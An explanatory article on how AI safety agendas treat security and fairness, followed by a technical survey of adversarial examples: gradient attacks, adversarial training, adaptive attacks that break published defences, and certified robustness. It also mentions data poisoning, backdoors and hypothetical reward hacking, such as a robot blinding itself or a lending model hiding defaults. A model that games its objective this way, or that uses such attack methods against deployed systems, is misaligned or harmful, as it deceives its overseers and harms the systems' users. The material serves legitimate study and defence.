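# Security and fairness in machine learning safety: adversarial attacks and automated discrimination

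## How early AI safety agendas listed security and fairness

Security and fairness are two areas of research on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn rules from examples instead of getting them from a programmer. Security researchers study how people deliberately make such programs misbehave and how to stop them. Fairness researchers study programs that treat some groups of people worse than others without adequate justification. Both areas border on AI safety, a field that starts instead from the worry that a system built with good intentions will do harm because its designers made a mistake. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) turned that worry into an influential list of technical problems, and near its end listed security and fairness among several "related problems". Researchers have drawn the boundaries of AI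 safety differently both before and since, which has changed which harms counted as safety problems.

### A model that scores loan applicants

A hypothetical bank wants a computer to help it decide who gets a loan. The *training data* are its records of 100,000 past loans. Each record contains what the bank knew when the customer applied (income, debts, years in the job, postcode) and whether the customer later repaid or defaulted. The *model* is a formula with many adjustable numbers. A clerk enters an applicant's details, and the formula estimates the probability, between 0 and 1, that the applicant will default. The bank refuses anyone whose estimate is above a cut-off.

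At the start the adjustable numbers are arbitrary and the estimates useless. Training changes the numbers a little at a time so that the estimates fit the records better, as measured by a formula called the *objective function*. For yes-or-no outcomes, a common choice gives each record a penalty of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model assigned to what actually happened. For a customer given a 90 per cent chance of default, the penalty is about 0.11 if they default and about 2.30 if they repay, since repayment was given only a 10 per cent chance. Training looks for the numbers that make the average penalty over all 100,000 records as small as possible. For systems that act over time, such as robots, designers usually write an objective to maximise and call it a *reward*.

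The bank's wishes affect training only through the objective function. Its formula, −ln(*p*), has no term for the law, the customer's welfare or who lives in which postcode, so none of these counts. The records are also limited because they describe past customers, and future applicants may be different people in a different economy.

### Accident, attack, misuse, discrimination

An *accident* is unintended harm from a system whose designers specified, trained or built it badly. Suppose the bank trains the model to predict first-year profit instead of default. Customers who pay late fees for eleven months and then go bankrupt are very profitable in their first year, so the model will favour them, even though nobody at the bank wanted that. More data will only make it better at finding them.

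An *attack* is a deliberate attempt to make a system behave in a way its operator does not want. For example, a loan broker might submit hundreds of invented applications, compare the scores, and find that splitting one large debt across four small accounts lowers the estimated risk. The broker then sells the trick to clients, whose finances have not changed.

*Misuse* means using a working system to harm others. A swindler with access to the scores picks out people in money trouble and offers them fake debt relief. The predictions are useful to the swindler because they are accurate.

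*Discrimination* is worse treatment or worse outcomes for a protected group without adequate justification. A *protected group* is a set of people who share a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, that law or ethics protects from unequal treatment. A bank may delete race from its records but keep the postcode. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, the postcode carries much of the same information, so the bank's model can still refuse loans to people from minority districts more often than their repayment records warrant.

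A single refusal can belong to several of these four categories because they describe different things. Accident and attack describe how a harm came about, misuse describes what somebody did with a system that works, and discrimination describes who bears the harm and whether anything justifies it.

A bank's model could turn down a woman with a steady income from a mostly Black district for different reasons. The bank may have rarely lent in her district, so its records hold few loans from there and the model's estimates are poor. This is an accident, but it is also discrimination because the errors fall on a protected group without good reason. Alternatively, a competitor's employee may have added several hundred invented defaults from her postcode to the records, hoping that the bank would give up the area. Corrupting training data so that the trained model misbehaves is an attack called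 *data poisoning*, and the applicant suffers the same discrimination. Or a manager may have chosen the postcode as an input because it would keep certain people out. This is misuse and deliberate discrimination, since the model does what its operator wants. The applicant is rejected in every case, but the remedies have little in common: more representative data, tighter control over who can edit the records, or a lawsuit.

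The working methods differ as well. The bank's security staff would begin with a *threat model* of the broker, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. The broker wants approvals, sees scores but not the formula, and can alter what clients declare about themselves but not what the credit bureau reports. If any of these facts changes, the defence must change too. For instance, an insider who can read the formula doesn't need trial applications. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, break a security problem down into an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability. Here the asset would be the reliability of the score, the adversary would be the broker, and the vulnerability would be the model's failure to add up small debts.

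A fairness analyst at the same bank would first have to settle which groups deserve protection, which outcome to compare between them (refusals, mistaken refusals or interest rates) and what would justify a gap. There may be no adversary. The analyst usually compares rates across whole groups, whereas the security staff worry about the one application that gets through.

### 2015: security as computer security

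The year before the accident agenda, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) set out a broader programme in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. They drafted it with input from attendees of a conference on the future of AI, and it became the basis for an open letter that gathered nearly 7,000 signatures. They used "robust" to mean that AI systems must do what people want them to do, and divided the computer science of robustness into four areas.

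Verification means trying to prove that a system has certain formal properties ("Did I build the system right?"). Validity concerns systems that meet their formal requirements but still do unwanted things ("Did I build the right system?"). Security means preventing intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties. Control concerns what people can still do once a flawed system is running.

The distinction between verification and validity matters for fairness. Russell and colleagues explain that a verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A system with such a proof can still go wrong if φ is false in the real world or ψ is the wrong requirement. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that is required to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it repeatedly tips out its container and cleans up the same dirt.

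For the bank, φ might be "new applicants resemble past customers" and ψ "no more than 5 per cent of approved loans default". A recession would make φ false. The bank could also satisfy ψ while refusing nearly everyone from one district, and no proof of ψ would reveal the problem. Discrimination by a model would therefore fit easily under validity, although Russell and colleagues did not put it there.

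The agenda's discussion of security would have been familiar to anyone who protects computer networks. According to the agenda, AI systems would make up a growing share of what cyberattackers can reach, and attackers would probably use AI themselves. The remedies included hardware and software designed to rule out exploitable flaws like those behind the Heartbleed and Bash bugs, which were notorious at the time. Machine learning appeared mostly as a tool for defenders, who could use it to detect intrusions, analyse malware and search code for weak points. The phrase "manipulation by unauthorized parties" is broad enough to cover the broker with the four small accounts, but the discussion never considers an attacker who leaves the software alone and feeds the model a misleading input. A longer companion document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, explains the same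 heading as "How can I prevent unauthorized access?", which doesn't cover the broker because he needs no access.

For the long-term part of the programme, the January 2015 version of *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, which the same three people drafted, broadens security to include building "containers" for very capable AI systems that might behave badly outside them. Computer security would then have to deal with attacks from "within" a system, where the AI itself is the attacker, as well as attacks from outsiders. This also makes accidents harder to distinguish from attacks, because on this account a system needs containing only if its designers failed to solve validity and control.

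The short-term part mentions race, class and gender under the forecasting of labour markets. Automation may push the distribution of income further towards a power law, in which a few people receive most of the total, and Russell and colleagues warn that the resulting disparity may fall "disproportionately along lines of race, class, and gender". Their concern is for people who lose their jobs to machines. The topics they list for law and ethics (liability for self-driving cars, machine ethics, autonomous weapons, privacy, professional ethics) do not include unfair judgements by machines. The companion survey lists fairness, along with compassion, generosity and mercy, as an example of the ethical values that a future system of human-level intelligence might need.

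### 2016: accidents, with neighbours

Amodei and colleagues, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, deliberately limited their paper to accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from the "poor design" of AI systems in real use. They thought research would make more progress on practical problems in the machine learning of the time than on superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals, which public discussion of AI accidents had focused on. In the introduction they strongly supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but said their paper was about another class of problem.

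"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorted accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may choose the wrong objective function, such as a bank's first-year profit, so that even perfect learning from unlimited data leads to harm. The designer may also know how to recognise a good result but find it impractical to check often, so that training has to rely on approximations that are easier to evaluate. Even with a sound objective, the system can make bad decisions because the training data are insufficient or "poorly curated", or because the model is too simple for the task.

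Five research problems follow from these sources. Negative side effects and reward hacking come from wrong objectives, scalable oversight from checks that take a lot of time or money, and safe exploration and distributional shift from the learning process. Amodei and colleagues illustrate each problem with a fictional office-cleaning robot. A bank that let its model grant and adjust loans on its own would face similar problems.

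| Problem | Cleaning robot | Lender's model |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because that way is faster | Raises profit by cutting off credit to a town, whose shops then close |
| Reward hacking | Disables its own vision so that it finds no mess | Rolls bad loans into new ones so that no default ever enters the records |
| Scalable oversight | Can rarely ask people whether it threw out something they wanted | Loan officers have time to review only a few decisions in a thousand |
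| Safe exploration | Tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet | Grants reckless loans to find out who repays |
| Distributional shift | Carries habits from the office onto a factory floor | Learned in a boom and scores applicants in a slump |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists security and fairness in its penultimate section, "Related Problems in Safety", alongside privacy, abuse, transparency and policy. Each of the six entries has a question and a few references. The fairness question is "How can we make sure ML systems don't discriminate?" and the security question is "What can a malicious adversary do to a ML system?" A footnote distinguishes security from abuse, which this report calls misuse. A criminal who tries to fool a face recognition system raises a security problem, while one who trains a "smart hacker" system to break into a website commits abuse. Amodei and colleagues give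 scope as their only reason for treating these topics so briefly. They say that many of the topics are closely related to or overlap with accidents, call research on them urgent, and expect that "fruitful intersection is likely to exist" with their own five problems.

Amodei and colleagues do not say what the intersections are, but some appear in the body of their paper, and the clearest concerns attackers. They point out that a reward may depend on a concept the system has to learn from data, such as whether a room looks clean, and that neural networks that learn such concepts are vulnerable to *adversarial examples*, inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. A robot that searches hard for high reward may find the same weaknesses with no attacker present. One of their proposed remedies for reward hacking is *adversarial training*, a method taken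 directly from security research that trains a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist them. Another is to isolate the agent from its reward signal in a sandbox, as security engineers isolate untrusted software.

The overlap with fairness is less obvious. Amodei and colleagues suggest studying distributional shift by training a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and testing it on noisy and accented speech, where systems of the time performed poorly and were overconfident in their mistakes. They treat accent and background noise as the same sort of difficulty, but an accent often goes with national origin or ethnicity, so a recogniser that fails for speakers with an accent may be discriminating against them. The same test could be used to study distributional shift or fairness, but only a fairness researcher would go on to ask whether the gap in performance is justified and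 who should bear its consequences.

The mathematics they describe for distributional shift also applies here, with the same limits. Write *x* for an applicant's details, *y* for the outcome, *p*₀ for the population in the records and *p*\* for the people who apply now. If the chance of each outcome given the details is the same in both populations, so that *p*₀(*y*|*x*) = *p*\*(*y*|*x*), the bank can correct for a change in who applies by giving each old record the weight *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*). Suppose that women make up 10 per cent of the records and half of today's applicants, and that nothing else about either group has changed. Each woman's record then counts 0.5/0.1 = 5 times and each man's 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56 times, which gives women and men equal total weight in the training data.

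Reweighting makes the estimates less stable because a few unusual records now carry five times the weight, and Amodei and colleagues warn that the variance of such estimates can be very large. They also call the assumption behind the method very strong and impossible to test. If the bank's managers used to steer women towards loans with harsher terms, for example, women in the records will have defaulted more often than they would have on ordinary terms. The chance of default given the details is then wrong for today's applicants, and reweighting gives the misleading records five times the weight. The bank cannot discover the error from its recent decisions, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A tool against accidents can therefore reduce the discrimination caused by having too few examples of a group, but amplify the discrimination caused by past unfairness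 in the records.

Wrong objectives can also cause unfairness, as a later section shows with a health-care algorithm that predicted cost when the hospitals using it cared about need. The evidence in Amodei and colleagues' own paper therefore supports their expectation that the topics would intersect. Their list obscured how deep the intersections went by presenting discrimination as a neighbouring topic, when it is often the harm an accident does to a particular group.

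### 2021: attackers come inside

Five years later, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which they called a revised and expanded collection of problems. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both this paper and the 2016 one. The new agenda covers robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, and includes attackers in all four parts.

Hendrycks and colleagues divide robustness into resistance to adversaries and resistance to rare and extreme events. They urge researchers to look beyond attacks that change an input by a tiny amount, because a malware author only needs a program to evade the detector and does not care whether it resembles a harmless one. They also ask for work on attackers who, like the broker, can submit inputs and see outputs but cannot inspect the model. Under monitoring, they discuss detecting malicious use and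 backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training. For example, a building's face recognition system might admit anyone who wears a particular piece of jewellery. Under systemic safety, they include the use of machine learning to defend against cyberattacks.

The passage on alignment comes closest to explaining why attackers belong in the core. Designers often have to use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity in place of the one that matters. Suppose the proxy is a neural network's estimate of how good an outcome is, and a second system has to maximise that estimate. The second system then has an incentive to find and exploit the network's errors, much as an attacker would. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a learned objective has to withstand optimisation just as a classifier has to withstand attack. The 2016 paper had made the same observation in passing. Here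 it is central to the argument, because if strong optimisation and hostile intent put the same pressure on a model, a safety agenda cannot easily leave out the research on hostile intent.

Hendrycks and colleagues give no such argument for fairness. They mention it in one sentence of the section on related research agendas, alongside AI policy, privacy and ethics, as part of a "large ecosystem of work" on the societal consequences of machine learning. They then write, "We strongly support research on these related areas", and turn, "for purposes of scope", to papers that outline paths towards safe systems. Read strictly, the remark about scope explains only which papers the section reviews. Neither the main text nor the appendix explains why a model that discriminates should fall outside safety.

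Hendrycks and colleagues define ML safety research as work to make the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Work on discrimination fits the first part of this definition, but the emphasis probably explains why it is marginal. The appendix rates each problem for importance, and even the lowest rating refers to reducing the risk of catastrophes. A hundred thousand wrongful loan refusals, each ordinary and none fatal, would barely count on such a scale. Methods for handling rare cases may still help reduce discrimination, because someone from a group that makes up 1 per cent of the training data is a rare case for the model. But the rare events that Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind are market crashes and strange stop signs that cause collisions, where a single failure is already a disaster.

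The agenda gave adversarial robustness a prominent place even though the same appendix rates it as the least neglected of all its problems and among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. This weakens another possible reason, which is that many other people were already working on fairness.

Fairness returns once in the core, in the passage on value learning, which means getting systems to represent what people care about. There, Hendrycks and colleagues name wellbeing, fairness and "people getting what they deserve" as important values, much as the companion survey of 2015 had done. Both documents treat fairness as something an advanced system should understand, but give less prominence to fairness as a property that somebody could check today in a bank's lending decisions. These ideas differ considerably, because a model could represent the concept of fairness very well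 while the lender running it still uses postcodes to decide on loans.

### 2025: sorting by intent

Lin and colleagues propose distinguishing safety from security by whether harm is intended. They define safety as the property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, data or conditions of use. They define security as the property of withstanding intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations while preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability. They object to broader uses of "safety", such as that of the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which counts malicious use as a safety risk.

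Their best argument for asking about intent before choosing a tool is a practical one, and it comes from sending messages over a noisy line. Alice can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and Bob can recompute it on arrival. If static has garbled a few characters, the numbers will almost certainly disagree. The checksum is useless against an eavesdropper who rewrites the message, because the eavesdropper can compute a new one to match. Alice then needs a code that depends on a secret key only she and Bob hold. The damage to the message may be identical in both cases, but the defence that works against random errors fails against a deliberate attacker.

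Lin and colleagues also count inherent bias as a safety problem. They give the example of a medical system that is secure against data breaches but unsafe because of the biases embedded in it. They treat discrimination as part of safety and attackers as a concern for a neighboring field, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues had done the reverse in 2021.

Under this test, the sparse records from the applicant's district are clearly a safety problem, since nobody meant any harm. The competitor's invented defaults are a security problem. If the model is biased in favour of some postcodes and the broker learns to give clients addresses there, a safety flaw has become a vulnerability. Lin and colleagues argue that predictable biases can give adversaries something to exploit, and that security breaches can in turn cause safety failures.

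The case of the manager who picked the postcode to keep certain people out is harder to classify. The harm is intentional, so it falls outside safety as they define it, yet nobody is attacking the system's data, algorithms or operations. Lin and colleagues assign deliberate misuse to security, but they describe malicious actors who exploit a system's weaknesses. This manager owns the system and exploits no weakness, and a security team would be working for the person it was supposed to stop. Milder cases are more common and no easier to classify. A bank may learn from an audit that its model refuses too many people from one district, and keep the model because it makes money. The bank did not intend the disparity when it built the model, but the disparity is hard to call unintended once the bank knows about it and keeps the model.

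The cases on hiring cover how discrimination law deals with intent. Intent is a difficult basis for classifying AI risks because it helps explain what caused a harm but reveals very little about who suffered it. Lin and colleagues' most useful point is that work on security or fairness can damage the other. They mention that aggressive adversarial training may reduce a model's fairness on ordinary inputs. The bank could face this problem as soon as it acted against the broker. If it retrained the model on applications with split debts, the model would learn to treat having several small accounts as a warning sign. Some people with such accounts are the broker's clients, but others are poor and have several small debts because no one would give them one large loan.

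## Image classifiers fooled by tiny changes

The loan broker had to find the bank's weak spot by trial and error. Someone who can read a model's formula can use calculus to find the most damaging change directly. Researchers worked out how to do this with image classifiers, which name what is in a picture. Many of the standard methods for attacking and defending machine learning come from that work.

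To a computer, a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 10,000 numbers, each between 0 for black and 1 for white. A colour picture has three numbers per pixel. The classifier turns the list into a confidence for every possible label and outputs the label with the highest confidence.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would give each one a wrong label. They got AlexNet, a leading network of the time, to label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich", although a person could hardly see that anything had changed. Random changes did far less harm. Even when random noise made handwritten digits barely readable to people, a network still classified about half of them correctly, but it got none right after the much smaller changes found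 by the search.

Many of the altered pictures also fooled networks with a different design or different training data. An attacker who cannot look inside a company's model can therefore train a substitute, alter pictures to fool it, and try them on the original.

The best-known example is a photograph of a panda in Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The network GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence. After the researchers changed the picture's pixel values by 0.007, some up and some down, GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence. The two pictures look identical. The example is also well known outside computer science, and *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints it with both confidence figures.

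*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that a brightness change of 0.007 is slightly too small for a standard 8-bit PNG file to record, so nobody could save the altered panda in that format. The attack works if the attacker can feed numbers straight into the network, but not if they can only hold a picture up to a camera.

### Why many small changes add up

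At first nobody knew why this happened, and some researchers blamed the extreme complexity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that even a very simple model has the same weakness if it has enough inputs.

Take a linear model, which multiplies each input *x*ᵢ by a fixed weight *w*ᵢ and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

A score above zero means "gibbon" and a score below zero means "panda". The attacker may change each input by at most ε. Changing input *i* by some amount moves the score by *w*ᵢ times that amount, so the most the attacker can gain from it is ε|*w*ᵢ|. To gain this much from every input at once, the attacker raises the inputs with positive weights by ε and lowers those with negative weights by ε. The score then rises by

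ε(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|) = ε × *n* × *m*,

where *m* is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign.

With 10,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and ε = 0.02, which is a fiftieth of each input's range, the shift is 0.02 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 2. Models often turn a score *s* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A shift of 2 can move the score from −1 to +1, which raises the probability of "gibbon" from 27 to 73 per cent.

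Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If the attacker tosses a coin for each input to decide whether to raise or lower it by 0.02, and all the weights have size 0.01, the score typically moves by about 0.02 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.02. That is a hundredth of the movement the chosen change produces, which explains why noise did so little harm in the 2013 experiments. The number of inputs also matters. A lender's model with 20 inputs has too few for small changes to add up to much, so the broker has to make a few large ones.

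Goodfellow and colleagues checked the argument on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 per cent. The most damaging change with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99 per cent. People can still read the digits easily despite a change of this size, because the pixels in these pictures are nearly all black or white.

### Following the gradient

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers deliberately build them from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. Near any given picture, an attacker can treat the network as a linear model and work out what that model's weights would be.

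The answer is the *gradient*, a list that gives, for each pixel, how fast the model's penalty rises as that pixel gets brighter. The penalty is the one that training tries to make small, such as −ln(*p*). Training changes the model's adjustable numbers to reduce it, whereas an attacker changes the pixels to increase it. If *L* is the penalty, θ the model's adjustable numbers, *x* the picture and *y* its correct label, the attacked picture is

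*x* + ε × sign(gradient of *L*(θ, *x*, *y*) with respect to *x*).

This method, called the *fast gradient sign method*, needs only one gradient per picture, and it made the classifier label the panda a gibbon. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a neural network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the digits altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

One big step relies on a straight-line approximation that gets less accurate with distance. A stronger attack, *projected gradient descent*, takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each. If a step moves a pixel more than ε from its original value, the attacker sets it back to the limit. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used up to 20 steps of 2 brightness levels each, with a limit of 8 levels out of 255.

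A repeated attack can still get stuck at a change that is bad for the model but far from the worst. To test how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues attacked each of several pictures from 100,000 random starting points within the limit. The attacks on each picture ended in many different places but reached nearly the same penalty. They took this as evidence that no attack based on gradients alone would do much better, though they could not rule out a few isolated changes that were much worse.

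### Training on attacked pictures

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked images as well as ordinary ones. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to ordinary images of digits and to images altered by the fast gradient sign method, and generated new attacks as the network changed. The network's error rate on such attacks fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, but its average confidence when it was wrong was still 81.4 per cent.

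The defence worked against the one-step attack it had practised on. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on large one-step changes had no resistance to the repeated attack. They proposed to define the goal first and look for a method afterwards. Ordinary training makes the average penalty small. Their version makes the average small when each picture has undergone the worst change that the attacker is allowed to make:

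minimise over θ: the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ the maximum over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

δ is a change to the picture, and *S* is the set of allowed changes, for example those that alter each number by at most ε. The attacker chooses δ to maximize the penalty inside the brackets, and the designer adjusts the network to minimize the resulting penalty. In practice, the program takes a batch of pictures, attacks each one with projected gradient descent, adjusts the network to reduce the penalty on the attacked pictures, and repeats. With seven attack steps per picture, this takes roughly eight times as many gradient calculations as ordinary training.

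On MNIST, the resulting network got more than 89 per cent of digits right under the strongest attacks that Mądry and colleagues tried. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats and ships, was much harder. Their network got 87.3 per cent of the ordinary photographs right and 45.8 per cent under a 20-step attack. The same design with ordinary training got 95.2 per cent of the ordinary photographs right, so the defence lowered accuracy on them by about 8 percentage points.

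Robust classifiers are harder to train partly because they need a more complicated boundary. An ordinary classifier has to put each training picture on the correct side of its boundary, while a robust one has to do the same for a whole box of possible pictures around each training picture. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against the repeated attack, the networks gave every picture the same label, though they could learn the task well from ordinary pictures.

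### Defences that only looked strong

The formula uses the worst allowed change, but an attack is not guaranteed to find it. An attack may fail because no harmful change exists or because it searched badly. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true value, and a better attack can lower the measured figure.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from papers that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted for 2018. The inventors argued that their defences resisted attackers with full access to the network, but none offered a proof. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call *obfuscated gradients*, meaning that the harmful changes still existed but attackers could no longer find them by following the gradient. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.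 The other two defences, both forms of adversarial training, held up.

One of the broken defences replaced every pixel value with a row of switches, so that 0.66 became six switches on and four off. A tiny change in brightness usually flips no switch, which leaves the attacker without a useful gradient. The inventors reported 80 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they combined the switches with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues left the switches in the network but replaced them with a smooth function when calculating the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30 per cent. Adversarial training alone reached about 50 per cent, so adding the switches had made the network weaker, because they had spoiled the attacks it was trained on.

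Another defence resized each picture at random and added a random border before classifying it. Its inventors reported 32.8 per cent accuracy under their strongest attack, and said that attacking the full range of random choices was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to zero with an attack that averaged the gradient over many random versions of the picture.

Both are examples of an *adaptive attack*, which someone designs after a defence is completely specified, using everything there is to know about it and restricted only by the threat model. Evaluations have to include such attacks because real attackers can respond to a defence, whereas the attacks in an inventor's own tests usually predate it. The defender also has the harder task, having to argue that no attack will succeed when an attacker needs only one that does.

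Athalye and colleagues list several signs that an evaluation has gone wrong. For example, a one-step attack may work better than a repeated one, or an attacker without access to the network may do better than one who has it. Accuracy may also stay above zero when the attacker can change the picture without limit, even though such an attacker could replace the panda with a photo of a gibbon.

Researchers have since agreed on a standard set of attacks to run first. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes this set, AutoAttack, as the current standard tool of RobustBench, the reference leaderboard for robust classifiers. AutoAttack combines four attacks and has no settings to adjust, so researchers testing their own defences cannot weaken it by accident. But it runs the same attacks on every defence instead of adapting to each one, so a defence could happen to resist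 these four and no others. RobustBench's organisers therefore also invite adaptive attacks from outsiders.

### Guarantees from random noise

A mathematical proof can rule out attacks that nobody has invented yet. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved such a guarantee for a method that works with any classifier. The method makes many copies of a picture and adds random noise to each, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The original classifier labels all the copies, and the most common label becomes the answer of the new, "smoothed" classifier.

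Let *pA* be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most frequent label and *pB* the probability that it gets the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every change to the picture that is shorter than

*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*)).

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the picture. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point with a fraction *p* of the area under a standard bell curve to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28.

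Suppose that σ = 0.5, *pA* = 0.9 and *pB* = 0.1. Then *R* = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64. An attacker could make a change of this length by moving one number by about 163 of 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 numbers by about 5 levels each, and neither would change the answer.

The proof works because an attacker who shifts the picture also shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily and most of the votes stay the same. With two labels, the worst case is a classifier whose boundary is flat and at right angles to the shift. The winning label's share of the votes then falls from *pA* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − *d*/σ), where *d* is the length of the shift and Φ(*z*) is the share of the bell curve to the left of *z*. In the example, a shift of 0.3 reduces the share from 90 to about 75 per cent, and a shift of 0.64 reduces it to half, beyond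 which the other label could win.

Nobody can calculate *pA* exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, we can be 99.9 per cent confident that *pA* is at least about 0.87, which lowers the guaranteed radius to roughly 0.55. The guarantee therefore holds only with that level of confidence. Sampling is also slow because it takes thousands of evaluations per picture. *RRISE* (2026) tries to replace them with one pass through a second model that predicts their result.

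The noise makes pictures harder to classify. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, one of Cohen and colleagues' classifiers got 67 per cent of ordinary photographs right. For 49 per cent, it was both right and guaranteed to stay right under any change shorter than 0.5, a figure called the *certified accuracy*. To extend the guarantee to changes shorter than 3, they needed four times as much noise, and ordinary accuracy fell to 44 per cent and certified accuracy to 12 per cent.

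### Accuracy in 2026

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with the best undefended models for the same pictures. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 99.5 per cent for the best undefended model. Under AutoAttack, which may change each pixel value by up to 8/255, the robust model's accuracy falls to 75.28 per cent. That is nearly 30 points above the 45.8 per cent reached in 2017, even though AutoAttack is a harder test than the one used then.

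Other collections are much harder than CIFAR-10, as the averages show.

| Pictures and limit on each number | Best undefended model, ordinary pictures | Defended models, ordinary pictures (average) | Defended models, under attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 8/255 | 99.5% | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 | 96.1% | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), 4/255 | 91.0% | 73.1% | 46.7% |

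The difference between the first two columns of figures overstates how much the defence reduces accuracy, because the best undefended models often use better network designs. When Bunzel compared defended models with undefended ones of the same or a similar design, accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

Robust accuracy also depends heavily on how the test limits the attacker's changes to an image. A model may resist small changes to every pixel but fail when the attacker makes large changes to a few. *Auto-ART* (2026) examined ten models under several kinds of limit and reports an average loss of about 23.5 points when the attacker can choose whichever kind works best.

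On CIFAR-10, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 84.3 per cent, and 69.8 per cent for the best earlier method in the same comparison. The new figure is higher than the 75.28 per cent on the leaderboard, but it applies to a far weaker attacker. Here the changes to a photograph's 3,072 numbers may total at most 0.5, half the range of a single number, whereas the leaderboard attacker may change every number by 8/255, a total of about 96. The method calculates the effect of the noise through a linear approximation of the network instead of sampling it, so the guarantee depends on how good the approximation is.

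### Attackers who ignore the limit

All these figures are for an attacker who starts from a given picture and changes it only slightly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real system where attackers would have to work this way, but found no convincing example. Spammers write their messages from scratch. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches crop or re-film the picture, and their viewers don't mind. A popular example in the research literature was a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car would misread it, but someone who wants to cause a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down.

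Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained, which nobody had managed to break within its limit. When they changed only the background pixels, with no limit on how much, the network got every picture wrong. In another attack, which required no knowledge of the network, they drew a line across the digit at a random angle. Half the time, they needed six tries or fewer to cause an error.

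In the simplest attack, the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. Any defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures makes this easier. Based on the CIFAR-10 figures for 2026, an attacker would need about 200 photographs on average to find an error in the best undefended model, but only about 16 for the most robust model.

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagreed with this part and gave his own view in a separate section. He argued that the number of errors matters less for security than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them at will and transfer them from one model to another. The fast gradient sign method lets attackers do all three. How much accuracy on ordinary photographs to give up should depend on how often attackers will be present. With the CIFAR-10 figures, and assuming the undefended model gets every attacked photograph wrong,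 the defended model makes fewer errors overall once attacks make up more than about 7 per cent of its inputs. At that rate, the 5.9 points lost on ordinary photographs equal the 75.28 points gained on attacked ones, when each is weighted by its frequency.

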